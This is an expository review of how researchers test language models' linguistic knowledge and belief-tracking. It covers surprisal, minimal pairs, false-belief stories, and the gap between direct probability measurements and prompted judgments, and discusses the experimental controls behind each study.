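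The same regularity affects the linear probes that Lee and colleagues trained on the models' hidden states at the verb. When the verb form changed, the probes separated plausible from implausible verbs almost perfectly, but they could have done this just by detecting the ending. When the nouns were swapped and the verb stayed the same, accuracy reached about 70% for the medium GPT-2 and the large BERT, and 80% to 90% for the large RoBERTa.

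To investigate why swaps are hard, they then compared only the smallest GPT-2 and the large RoBERTa. In each model, they picked the attention head that gave the most weight to the subject when the model processed the verb. In the smallest GPT-2, this head gave the subject a weight of 0.53 and the object 0.18 in the plausible swap sentences, and the weights were almost the same in the implausible ones. They infer that the model identifies the subject correctly but has trouble using that information to judge the verb.

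This inference is weak because they chose the head for its attention to subjects. In the example sentences, the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a head that attends to the nearest noun would give similar results. Sentences such as "which customer the waitress near the counter served" would distinguish between the two explanations.

### When association favours the wrong answer

Swapping nouns keeps association equal in the two sentences. A harsher control makes it favour the wrong one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, used sentences that begin "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and varied the last word:

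| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The models did well when possibility, typicality and association all favoured the same answer, as with "doctor" against "stamp". When only possibility favoured the right answer, as with "guest" against "medication", every model scored at or below chance in both English and Mandarin. The models included versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

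Larger models did no better on pairs like "guest" and "medication". Michaelov and colleagues followed Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. Accuracy generally rose on the other comparisons, but on these pairs it never rose above chance, and in the larger models it tended to fall as training went on.

The English results rest on 154 pairs per comparison, and every impossible sentence describes an inanimate thing doing something only a living thing can do. The results show that association can outweigh possibility in a sentence's probability, but the models may still encode the difference between possible and impossible events. Probability also depends on how likely people are to express the content, and people rarely write about guests discovering cures.

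### Where will Sean look for the book?

Researchers have also used probabilities to test whether models track what a character believes. Psychologists test this in children with the false-belief task, in which somebody moves an object and a character may or may not know it was moved.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 new stories of this kind. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean either watches her do it or is out of the room. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the researchers compute the log-odds of the two locations:

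log-odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

The result should be positive if Sean was away and negative if he watched. Since both versions compare the same two words, a general preference for "box" can't explain a difference between the versions. Each story also mentions both locations twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which last. A model that always chose the last-mentioned location would be right half the time.

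GPT-3 gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of the 192 versions, and its log-odds shifted in the right direction with Sean's knowledge. People, who filled in the last word themselves, were right 82.7% of the time, but that figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly because they failed questions about where the object had been. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Excluding people who were probably not paying attention is reasonable, but the 8-point human advantage depends on it.

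In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran the same stories on 41 open-weight models. In 14 of them, the log-odds depended significantly on the character's knowledge. The best models matched GPT-3's 74.5%, but the average was 56.4%. Larger models tended to do better.

As with the pronoun tests, a model can shift in the right direction and still give the wrong answer. If its log-odds for "box" were 3 when Sean was away and 1 when he watched, it would favour "box" both times and get half the answers wrong.

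New stories protect against memorisation only until they go online. The original stories had been public for some time when developers trained several of the models in the 2026 study, so these models may have seen them. The low scores suggest that any such exposure didn't help much. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models.

### Changing the story so that the answer changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered tasks that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what Sam believes is inside. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent and 98% when Sam couldn't read.

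Another story tests more directly for a pattern learned in training. In the standard task, the right answer is always the object's old location. In this story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. A model that had learned only to answer with the old location would be right about where John thinks the cat is but wrong about Mark, who moved it himself. GPT-3.5, completing a sentence about where Mark thinks the cat is, gave "basket" a probability of 99%.

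The evidence is striking but thin, since it comes from a few stories and one old model and has no human data for comparison. The story about Mark also says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which may encourage the wrong answer. Some results were also fragile. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn" as what Sam loves eating, but it had favoured "chocolate" when the story contained an accidental extra space.

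A model can answer an altered story wrongly even if it can track beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories step by step to see where models go wrong. They found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. The task requires this inference about seeing, but a model that fails to make it could still handle beliefs correctly when the story states what the character saw.

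Later models have done better on the standard task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4, now several generations old, passed the original version but did not always generalise to reworded ones.

### What a false-belief score can show

A good score on counterbalanced stories shows that the model's probabilities depend on events that determine what the character knows. It also makes simple rules about word order or frequency an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show what produces the dependence, since a phrase like "while he is away" may make the old location more probable without the model representing anyone's belief. In another of Ullman's stories, Mark phones John to tell him about the move, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 still gave the old location a probability of 97%, as we would expect if it relied on such a phrase.

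Trott and colleagues (2022) describe several ways to interpret a model's success on a task that tests whether it can attribute beliefs. One is to apply the standard researchers use for infants and apes, and credit the model with some of this ability. Another is to hold that a language model cannot have the ability, so its success shows that the task is flawed. A third, which Ullman holds, is that the task is valid for people but not for models, because models may solve it differently. Researchers cannot choose between these views from the scores alone.

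Trott and colleagues take up a proposal from animal research to test many situations that prevent someone from seeing, such as closed eyes, a barrier or a turned head. If a model's predictions change correctly in all of them, and change back when the character learns the truth in some other way, it becomes less plausible that the model relies on a separate verbal cue for each situation.

Researchers can also use the scores to test the theory that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from language, by checking whether the statistics of text are enough to produce the human pattern. In the 2026 study, people were more sensitive to a character's knowledge than any of the 41 models. But both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", and the size of this effect in people fell within the range found across the models.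 Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could in principle explain the effect of "thinks", but not people's full sensitivity to what a character knows.

### Finding sentences on which models disagree

All these controls depend on an experimenter thinking of the right rival explanation. *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, a 2022 preprint by Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, used the language models themselves to find informative sentences. It looked for controversial pairs, in which one model gives the first sentence the higher probability and another model gives it to the second. People then chose the sentence they would be more likely to encounter, and either choice meant that one of the models had predicted wrongly.

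They compared nine models, ranging from tables of two-word and three-word sequences to GPT-2. On 90 random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, any two models agreed 84.5% of the time on average. All nine predicted the human choices better than chance, with no significant differences between them. On these sentences alone, a table of two-word sequences seemed to model human judgments about as well as GPT-2.

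The 360 controversial pairs of natural sentences separated the models clearly. GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best, and the two-word table was worst.

Golan and colleagues also had a program write controversial sentences. It started from a natural sentence and replaced words to lower the sentence's probability under one model without lowering it under the other. It turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was less probable under GPT-2 but not under another model, ELECTRA. On synthetic pairs, the simplest models agreed with people's choices far less than 50% of the time. Even GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a much higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people chose the second sentence.

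These scores don't estimate how often a model makes mistakes on ordinary text, because the program searched for the model's weaknesses. The models are also outdated. But the method works for any two systems that assign probabilities, so a researcher could use it to compare a current language model with a simple model of word association. Handwritten pairs like "guest" and "medication" serve a similar purpose.

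### Evidence that goes beyond surprisal

Invented words can rule out memory for particular sequences as an explanation. A researcher could train a model briefly on a few sentences with an invented verb, such as "The nurse blicked the cup", and then test whether it expects the passive "The cup was blicked", which it can't have seen before. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models' generalisations about argument roles depend largely on having seen the particular word forms in training. Tests with rare words, or with familiar words in nonsense sentences, are weaker controls because the model has usually seen the words.

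Another approach is to control the training text. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* removed every example of a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from its models' training text. The models still learned it better than versions with the words in the wrong order, so they can't have memorised it from examples. Kauf and colleagues mention a small recurrent network that learned about certain events from a small set of curated sentences. Such experiments require training a model from scratch, which usually means a small one, and larger models may learn differently.

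Researchers can also examine and change a model's hidden states. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied four kinds of event, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). The last two are a useful contrast because people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely but still tell them apart (*Shades of Zero*, 2025).

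For each two categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched sentences, subtracted one hidden state from the other at the final full stop, and averaged the results over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (h₊ − h₋)

The vector v is a direction in the network's internal space. A new pair was classified by which sentence's hidden state lay further along v. The vectors were built from violations of physics and from abstract nouns in place of concrete ones, then tested on other violations, such as laptops that buy teachers. Testing on different violations guards against a direction that captures only one narrow kind of oddness.

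In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability in every comparison. They also did better on pairs from Michaelov and colleagues' English materials in which word association favours the wrong sentence. So the distinction that those models' probabilities often failed to show was at least partly present in the hidden states of similar models.

A direction that separates the categories could still have no effect on what the model writes. An intervention tests this by adding the vector to the hidden state while the model is running:

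h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the size of the push. If the text then moves towards the chosen category, the direction can affect the output. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that such steering works. But successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. A stronger test would remove the direction and check whether the preference for possible events weakens while preferences about grammar stay the same.

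### Ratings on a scale

The simpler explanations also apply when researchers use surprisal to study things other than grammar. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* prompts a model for a rating, such as how ecological an entity is from 1 to 9, and measures the surprisal of each number. The number with the lowest surprisal counts as the model's answer.

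In one test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models gave "bug" a high ecological score in a sentence about a garden and a high technological score in one about software. Using the same word in both sentences controls for the word itself but not for the words around it. "Garden", "flowers" and "nectar" could raise the ecological score by association, even if the model had not identified the sense of "bug". A sentence about a software bug in a gardening app would be a harder test.

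A model can also favor some numbers regardless of what it is rating. The 3-billion-parameter model gave "bug" a score of 1 on every dimension in both senses, which may reflect a general preference for "1" after such a prompt. Reversing the scale would reveal this preference, as would measuring the probability of each number after a prompt with nothing to rate. The paper does not explicitly correct for it.

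In another task, the model judges whether a statement expresses a causal relationship. Of the 100 statements, 63 do not, so a model that always answered "False" would be right 63% of the time. The four models' average scores ranged from 53.3% to 77.2%, and the best is less impressive against this 63% baseline than against 50%. Many of the causal statements contain words such as "causes". To check that a model isn't just responding to those words, the test would need non-causal statements that contain them, such as "The report lists the causes".

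## Why do probabilities and direct questions give different answers?

A researcher can test in two ways whether a language model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". In direct probability measurement, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. In metalinguistic prompting, the researcher shows the model both sentences and asks which is better English. The two methods often give different results, and researchers have used them to draw opposite conclusions about the same models.

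### What a question adds

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so the direct measurement depends only on whether "has studied" or "have studied" is more probable after those words. With the prompt, the researcher labels the sentences 1 and 2 and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. A model that has learned agreement can still fail this test, because it also has to interpret the question, take "better" to refer to grammar rather than style, compare two sentences in its context and connect the result with the right number.

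A model may also favour one number whatever the sentences are. Let m be its preference for the grammatical sentence and b its general preference for "1", both measured as differences in log-probability. The measured preference for the right answer is m + b when the grammatical sentence comes first and m − b when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives m, which removes the bias.

Presenting the sentences in both orders cancels the bias only if the researcher averages the log-probabilities. Suppose the model's preference for the grammatical sentence, m, is 1 bit and its bias toward answering "1", b, is 3 bits. The right answer leads by 4 bits in one order and trails by 2 in the other, so the model picks "1" both times. A researcher who marks each answer right or wrong and averages the marks will report 50%, the same as guessing, even though the model consistently prefers the grammatical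 sentence.

### Four experiments from 2023

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct measurement of probabilities with three kinds of prompt. They tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, all of which are now outdated.

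| Task | Example | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large **wings** | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose between two last words | The archer released the **arrow/interview** | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence at a time | Is "Every child has studied" a good sentence? | 345 pairs from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP |
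| Choose between two sentences | Which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"? | The same 735 pairs |

One kind of prompt was a simple question, and another was an instruction that began by telling the model it was a helpful writing assistant. The third kind of prompt put the test sentence furthest from where the model had to answer.

Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted the last word of a sentence best when instructed to. For every model that scored above chance, prompted accuracy was higher when the prompt showed both sentences instead of one.

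The item-by-item correlation between the two methods also weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the prompt became less like the bare sentence. We would expect this if each additional step between the model's predictions and its answer can introduce an error.

Two of the comparisons favour measuring probabilities directly for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. In the first task, the score was the log-probability of the word that actually came next, but the prompts asked which word was most likely. Suppose a model predicts "are" with a probability of 0.6 and "were" with 0.3. To answer the question perfectly, it should give "are" a probability close to 1. That would leave almost no probability for "were", so the model would get a very low score whenever "were" was the actual word.

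In the third task, the direct method still compared the two sentences, while the prompted model had to answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after the grammatical sentence and 0.6 after the ungrammatical one would answer "Yes" to both and score 50%. The fourth task avoids both problems, so its results are the fairest evidence that prompting lowered these models' scores.

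Direct measurement does not always give the higher score. In a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, GPT-3.5 scored 60% on sentence comparisons by direct measurement and 80% with each of the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English benefited from the additional Chinese text in the prompt.

### Eighty sentences and two verdicts

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) used only direct questions in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested ChatGPT and two earlier OpenAI models, davinci2 and davinci3, on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times per sentence, for a total of 800 answers per model.

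| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers overall | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns follow from the other two because half the sentences were grammatical. The models answered "yes" far too often, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, where 80 people given the same question did much better. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were insensitive to grammatical violations. But all three models answered "yes" 11 to 18 percentage points more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, so their answers reflected some information about grammar.

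The models also changed their answers about 22% of the time from one presentation of a sentence to the next. Dentella and colleagues argue that a model should be at least as stable as a person because it doesn't get tired or distracted. However, they ran the models on default settings, which normally pick each token at random according to its probability. A model with a fixed 0.88 probability of saying "yes" would change its answer 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time. A model's answers can therefore vary even when its probabilities stay the same, although this much variation does show that the probabilities were not close to 0 or 1.

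In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a matched partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities of the two. Both davinci models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in a sentence that begins "The manuscript that the author who the editor...". People had also done no better than chance on those sentences, with 47.1% accuracy.

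The size of the surprisal difference also correlated with how many people accepted each sentence (−0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3). Hu and colleagues add that some of the original labels were doubtful. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

They also repeated the questions with the exact instructions people had received, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if it was not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. The davinci models still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people when scored against the original labels. So davinci3 could score close to 100% or close to chance on nearly the same sentences, depending on how the researchers tested it.

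### Is the comparison with people fair?

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that the reanalysis replaced absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs. People had judged one sentence at a time, so the models' test was easier. On single sentences, the best surprisal threshold classified only 60% correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, which is about as accurate as the models' answers to the direct question. But a model with perfect grammar could also fail this test, as it could the threshold test on BLiMP.

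In a longer article, Leivada and colleagues also examine how the reanalysis coded the models' replies. One model answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which the reanalysis counted as a correct "C". It left out another reply that contained neither letter. If all such replies count as errors, people are again more accurate than the davinci models. This is a reasonable complaint about individual replies, but the original study also left out data, from 14 people who failed attention checks.

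Leivada and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have included the test sentences, which were online by then. They also argue that the original paper made only a narrower claim about judging sentences, and did not deny that models could form grammatical generalisations. But the paper's 2023 discussion did say that the most straightforward explanation was that the models had learned neither the relevant rules of grammar nor the meanings of words.

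The results on pairs are strong evidence against that explanation, since models with no knowledge of the rules should not prefer the grammatical sentence almost every time. The answers to questions show that the davinci models could not judge a sentence as people do. These findings are compatible, because preferring the grammatical sentence in a pair doesn't show that a model can make such judgments.

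### Task demands

Hu and Frank explain such gaps with an idea from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a task because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember, even though they have the ability the task is meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands.

A simple model shows how they could work. Suppose a language model can handle the question format with probability a and guesses otherwise, and that it prefers the grammatical sentence in a proportion k of pairs. Its accuracy on a two-way question is then:

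accuracy = a · k + (1 − a) · ½

Suppose a model answers two-choice questions about grammar. It uses its grammatical knowledge on a fraction a of them, with accuracy k, and guesses on the rest. If k is 0.8, a model with a = 0.1 scores 53% and one with a = 0.9 scores 77%. The first appears to know almost nothing about grammar, but the two models differ only in how they handle the question.

Hu and Frank predicted that weaker models would lose more from demanding tasks. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on two contrasts:

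- **Writing an answer or choosing one.** The models completed number patterns and solved problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair when the two cost $13 in total. (The answer is $1.50, not $3.)
- **Answering a question about language or having one's probabilities measured.** The models predicted the last word of a passage and chose between the sentences of a minimal pair.

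The gap between the easier and the harder format shrank significantly with model size in three of the four tasks. The exception was the set of problems with an intuitive but wrong answer, which the larger models strongly preferred. The gap also shrank during the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its direct word predictions stopped improving early, while its answers to questions kept improving.

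Hu and Frank suggest that larger models may be better at interpreting a question and at retaining an intermediate result while they process the rest of the prompt, but acknowledge that their notion of a task demand is informal. The evidence is also weaker for grammar than for word prediction. The interaction with model size was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo models stayed near chance on the question at every size. The experiment averaged right and wrong answers over the two orders, so a preference for answering with one number could explain some of those chance scores.

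Leivada and colleagues reply that judging a sentence is extremely easy for people, so researchers can't treat it as a demanding task when they compare people with models. But a task that is easy for people can be demanding for a model. Adults have answered questions all their lives, whereas a base model has only learned to continue text, and in text, many things besides an answer can follow a question.

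The critics have a better argument about the burden of proof. If defenders can dismiss every failed test as too demanding, no result could count against the claim that models have human-like linguistic abilities. Defenders who attribute a failure to task demands therefore have to make predictions that could turn out to be false. Hu and Frank's prediction about model size is one example. Another would be that rewording the question should improve the answers, even if the new wording gives no information about the grammar.

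### Do models report their own probabilities?

Large models usually answer such questions correctly, but their answers could come from something other than the probabilities they assign to sentences, such as rules learned from grammar books and language forums. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities.

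They used 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and 1,048 sentence pairs. For each pair, they measured how strongly a model's probabilities favoured one sentence over the other, and how strongly its answers to eight prompts did. They averaged the answer measure over both orders of the sentences in the prompt. Some prompts asked which sentence was grammatical, and others asked which one the model was more likely to produce.

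Both methods gave accurate results, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was only about 0.25. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 85% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on 74.5% of pairs, because 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only 81%. A model can therefore be highly accurate on both tests and still get different pairs wrong on each.

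To test for introspection, Song and colleagues correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. A model's answers could match its own probabilities better than a dissimilar model's just because the two models learned different things. The informative comparison is therefore with a near copy, such as a version of OLMo trained on the same data in a different order. If models have special access to their own probabilities, their answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near copy's.

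The models' answers to direct questions did not match their own probabilities more closely than they matched another model's. For the OLMo models, on pairs where the models or methods disagreed, the answers had an average correlation of 0.134 with the model's own probabilities and 0.145 with another model's. On all the pairs, both correlations were about 0.36. The same held when the task was to choose the next word of a sentence.

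The test may have had little power to detect introspection, because nearly identical models assign such similar probabilities that their answers have little difference to reflect. To make the models' probabilities differ more, Song and colleagues also used nonsense sentences and random words. But the models' answers on those materials were close to random, so they are poor evidence about where the answers come from. The results are stronger evidence against a large advantage for a model's own probabilities than against a small one.

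*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could. Song and colleagues point out that those models had extra training in predicting themselves, and that the study did not control for how similar the models were. *Looking Inward* also found that the models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would change their own answers, and that they failed to predict some properties of longer responses.

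A model's answer to a direct question about a sentence is therefore weak evidence about the probabilities it uses to generate text. People may not have perfect access to their grammar either, but linguists have long checked human judgments against other evidence, such as what people say and how fast they read.

### Which method shows competence?

Hu and Levy suggest that if a language model's competence differs from its performance, its string probabilities are the natural measure of competence, while its answers to prompts are performance. They contrast this with Roni Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike a person, it cannot recover from an error given more time. Katzir's argument is now harder to defend because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the extra time often helps them.

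But identifying competence with string probabilities also has problems. Scoring a string is itself a task, and the researcher has to choose the context, the target span and the correction for length. Each choice can make a model seem to know less than it does, and the Chinese result may be an example. In Song and colleagues' experiment, models with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when they answered questions than when the researchers compared their string probabilities. If string probabilities were competence and answers were only a noisy report of it, the answers should not have been more accurate.

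One explanation is that total probability also reflects differences unrelated to grammar, which a direct question can filter out. Even in a well-written minimal pair, the two sentences rarely match perfectly in wording and content, and a question about grammar can lead the model to ignore such differences. The probes on hidden states described earlier also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, so larger models may be able to use the information in those states when asked about grammar.

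It seems safer to treat the two methods as measuring performance on different tasks. Success on either, with good controls, is evidence of some knowledge, but failure on one doesn't settle how the model would do on the other. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for overlooking the possibility that a model failed for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. Models can fail for such reasons when tested with probabilities as well as with prompts.

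Which failure matters depends on what the researcher or user needs. Someone studying whether text alone contains enough information to learn agreement should care about any trace of it in the model, even one that doesn't appear in the model's answers to direct questions. A teacher who wants software to mark students' essays needs correct judgments of single sentences. A preference between matched pairs is little help if the software labels 84% of ungrammatical sentences as correct. For someone who uses a model to write reports, a count of errors in the model's own text is more useful than either test.

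### What instruction tuning changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on good responses, and often on ratings of its responses. This changes the probabilities that a surprisal experiment measures. In a common form of training on ratings, the developer rewards highly rated responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Let r(x) be the reward for a response x in context C, and let β set the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, the tuned model's probabilities are:

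P_tuned(x | C) = P_base(x | C) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every response to C. It therefore cancels when we compare a grammatical response x with an ungrammatical one x′:

ln [P_tuned(x | C) / P_tuned(x′ | C)] = ln [P_base(x | C) / P_base(x′ | C)] + [r(x) − r(x′)] / β

The first term on the right is the base model's preference, and the second is the difference in reward. If raters dislike agreement errors, tuning will widen the gap between "has studied" and "have studied" even if the model learns nothing new about English. If raters prefer a certain length or tone, tuning will also shift comparisons that have nothing to do with grammar. A tuned model's surprisal therefore reflects both how often a string would occur in text and what raters liked.

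Real training only approximates this formula and mostly covers responses to requests, so its effect on an isolated test sentence is harder to predict. A tuned model also normally receives text in a conversation format with special markers, so a bare sentence is unlike most of its later training input.

Tuning has had mixed effects in experiments. As described earlier, it lowered Mistral's accuracy on unlikely events. Song and colleagues found that the probabilities of base and tuned versions of a model were more alike than those of unrelated models, but still measurably different. The tuned models' answers also predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted those of their base versions. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how best to test tuned models on minimal pairs. The base version, where the developer has released it, is the better choice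 for studying what a model learned from text.

### Who can still measure probabilities?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute the probability of any string. But when a company offers a model only through an online service, it decides whether users can see those probabilities. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Leivada and colleagues point out that the researchers behind the 2024 reanalysis had to question GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 directly, although they considered this the worse method.

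Song and colleagues tested only open models because, they said, researchers could not get the access they needed to most commercial models as of March 2025. In work from November 2026, Tang and Qu put questions to three commercial models but measured probabilities only in small open ones.

Some services return only the probabilities of the tokens that a model generates, or of a few likely alternatives. These can be enough to compare "1" with "2" after a question, but not to compute the surprisal of a sentence that the experimenter supplies, especially an ungrammatical one whose tokens may not be among the likely alternatives. Researchers who want to study one of the leading closed models should check that the service returns probabilities for text they supply, even if it advertises token probabilities.

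### Do questions still underestimate current models?

For short English minimal pairs, direct questions probably no longer underestimate what the strongest models know. The majority answer of the commercial models that Tang and Qu tested almost always matched BLiMP's label, so the questions could have missed little knowledge. BLiMP has been public since 2019, so the models may have seen some of the items with their labels. But the results from open models with at least 70 billion parameters support the same conclusion, and the researchers could compare probabilities and direct questions on the same model.

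Song and colleagues found that models below 70 billion parameters still did better by direct measurement. Letting a model explain itself before it answers doesn't always help. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) found that models often begin by paraphrasing or translating the two sentences, which loses the grammatical detail that distinguishes them. If a model restates both "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" as "all the children studied", the restatements no longer contain the error.

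OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from early 2025, also made errors on harder questions. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues asked it to assess 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but it also rejected three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical, so it did not show the bias towards "yes" from 2023. In another test, it placed only one of ten partly acceptable sentences in the right category.

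Some of these errors are debatable. The model rejected "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is something like a prize. It also rejected "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which many textbooks would mark as ungrammatical too. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", but people also tend to accept sentences of this kind at first, which is why they are known as illusions.

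The model failed more clearly with an invented word, "glart", which could be a noun or a verb. It accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" with three extra copies of "glarts" on the end, and drew a tree that did not match the string. Murphy and colleagues describe their samples as small and unsystematic, and they had no probabilities to compare with the model's answers. Their results show that this model made mistakes when asked, but not whether its predictions contained the right distinctions.

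Reasoning also makes a correct answer ambiguous in a new way. A reasoning model can state the rule that "every" takes a singular verb, apply it to both sentences and choose the right one. That would show that the model can use an explicit rule, but not whether the same rule governs its writing when it hasn't been asked about grammar.

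## Does model surprisal measure what human readers find hard?

Researchers who use a model's surprisal to study readers usually rely on surprisal theory, a linking hypothesis that John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008. It holds that a word's difficulty rises in a straight line with its surprisal:

difficulty(w | C) = a · S(w | C) + b

The rate a might be in milliseconds per bit, and b covers whatever doesn't depend on predictability. The surprisal in this equation is the reader's, but researchers substitute a language model's. If a prediction fails, either the theory or that substitution could be wrong.

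### Surprisal as a change in belief

Levy gave a reason why effort should depend on the logarithm of probability. Suppose a reader, partway through a sentence, is considering four ways it could continue, each with its own words and structure. The next word rules out two of them.

| Analysis | Belief before the word | Fits the word? | Belief after the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | No | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | No | 0 |
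| C | 1/8 | Yes | 1/2 |
| D | 1/8 | Yes | 1/2 |

The word had a probability of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The standard measure of how far beliefs have moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(after) · log₂ [P(after) / P(before)]

C and D each became four times as probable, which is 2 bits, so the KL divergence is ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2 bits. It always equals the surprisal, because the probabilities of the surviving analyses all grow by the same factor, one divided by the word's probability. Levy suggested that a larger change in belief takes more effort because the brain has to reallocate more of its resources. On this view, a garden-path sentence is hard because one word rules out the analyses the reader had considered almost certain.

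The equality holds only if each analysis specifies the words as well as the structure. "Tuvalu" in "She lives in Tuvalu" has high surprisal because it is rare, but it gives readers no reason to revise the sentence's structure. Surprisal theory therefore implies that a bit of surprisal adds the same difficulty whether it comes from a rare word or a misread structure, which is a strong claim.

### Evidence from ordinary reading

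The theory predicts the shape of the relationship between probability and reading time. Raising a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 is a 99-fold increase, as is raising it from 0.01 to 0.99. Each change lowers surprisal by 6.6 bits, so they should shorten reading time by the same amount. If reading time were linear in probability instead, the second change would shorten it 100 times as much.

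Cloze tests can't show which prediction is right, because distinguishing a probability of 1/1,000 from 1/10,000 would take an enormous number of participants. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy used a statistical language model instead, and in 2013 they reported a logarithmic relationship between probability and difficulty. Cory Shain and colleagues found the same in 2024 with large neural models. *surprisal is Not a Theory* describes both results and notes that the question is still open. One group has argued that difficulty depends on probability itself, and another that explaining all the behavioural and brain data requires a combination of probability and its logarithm.

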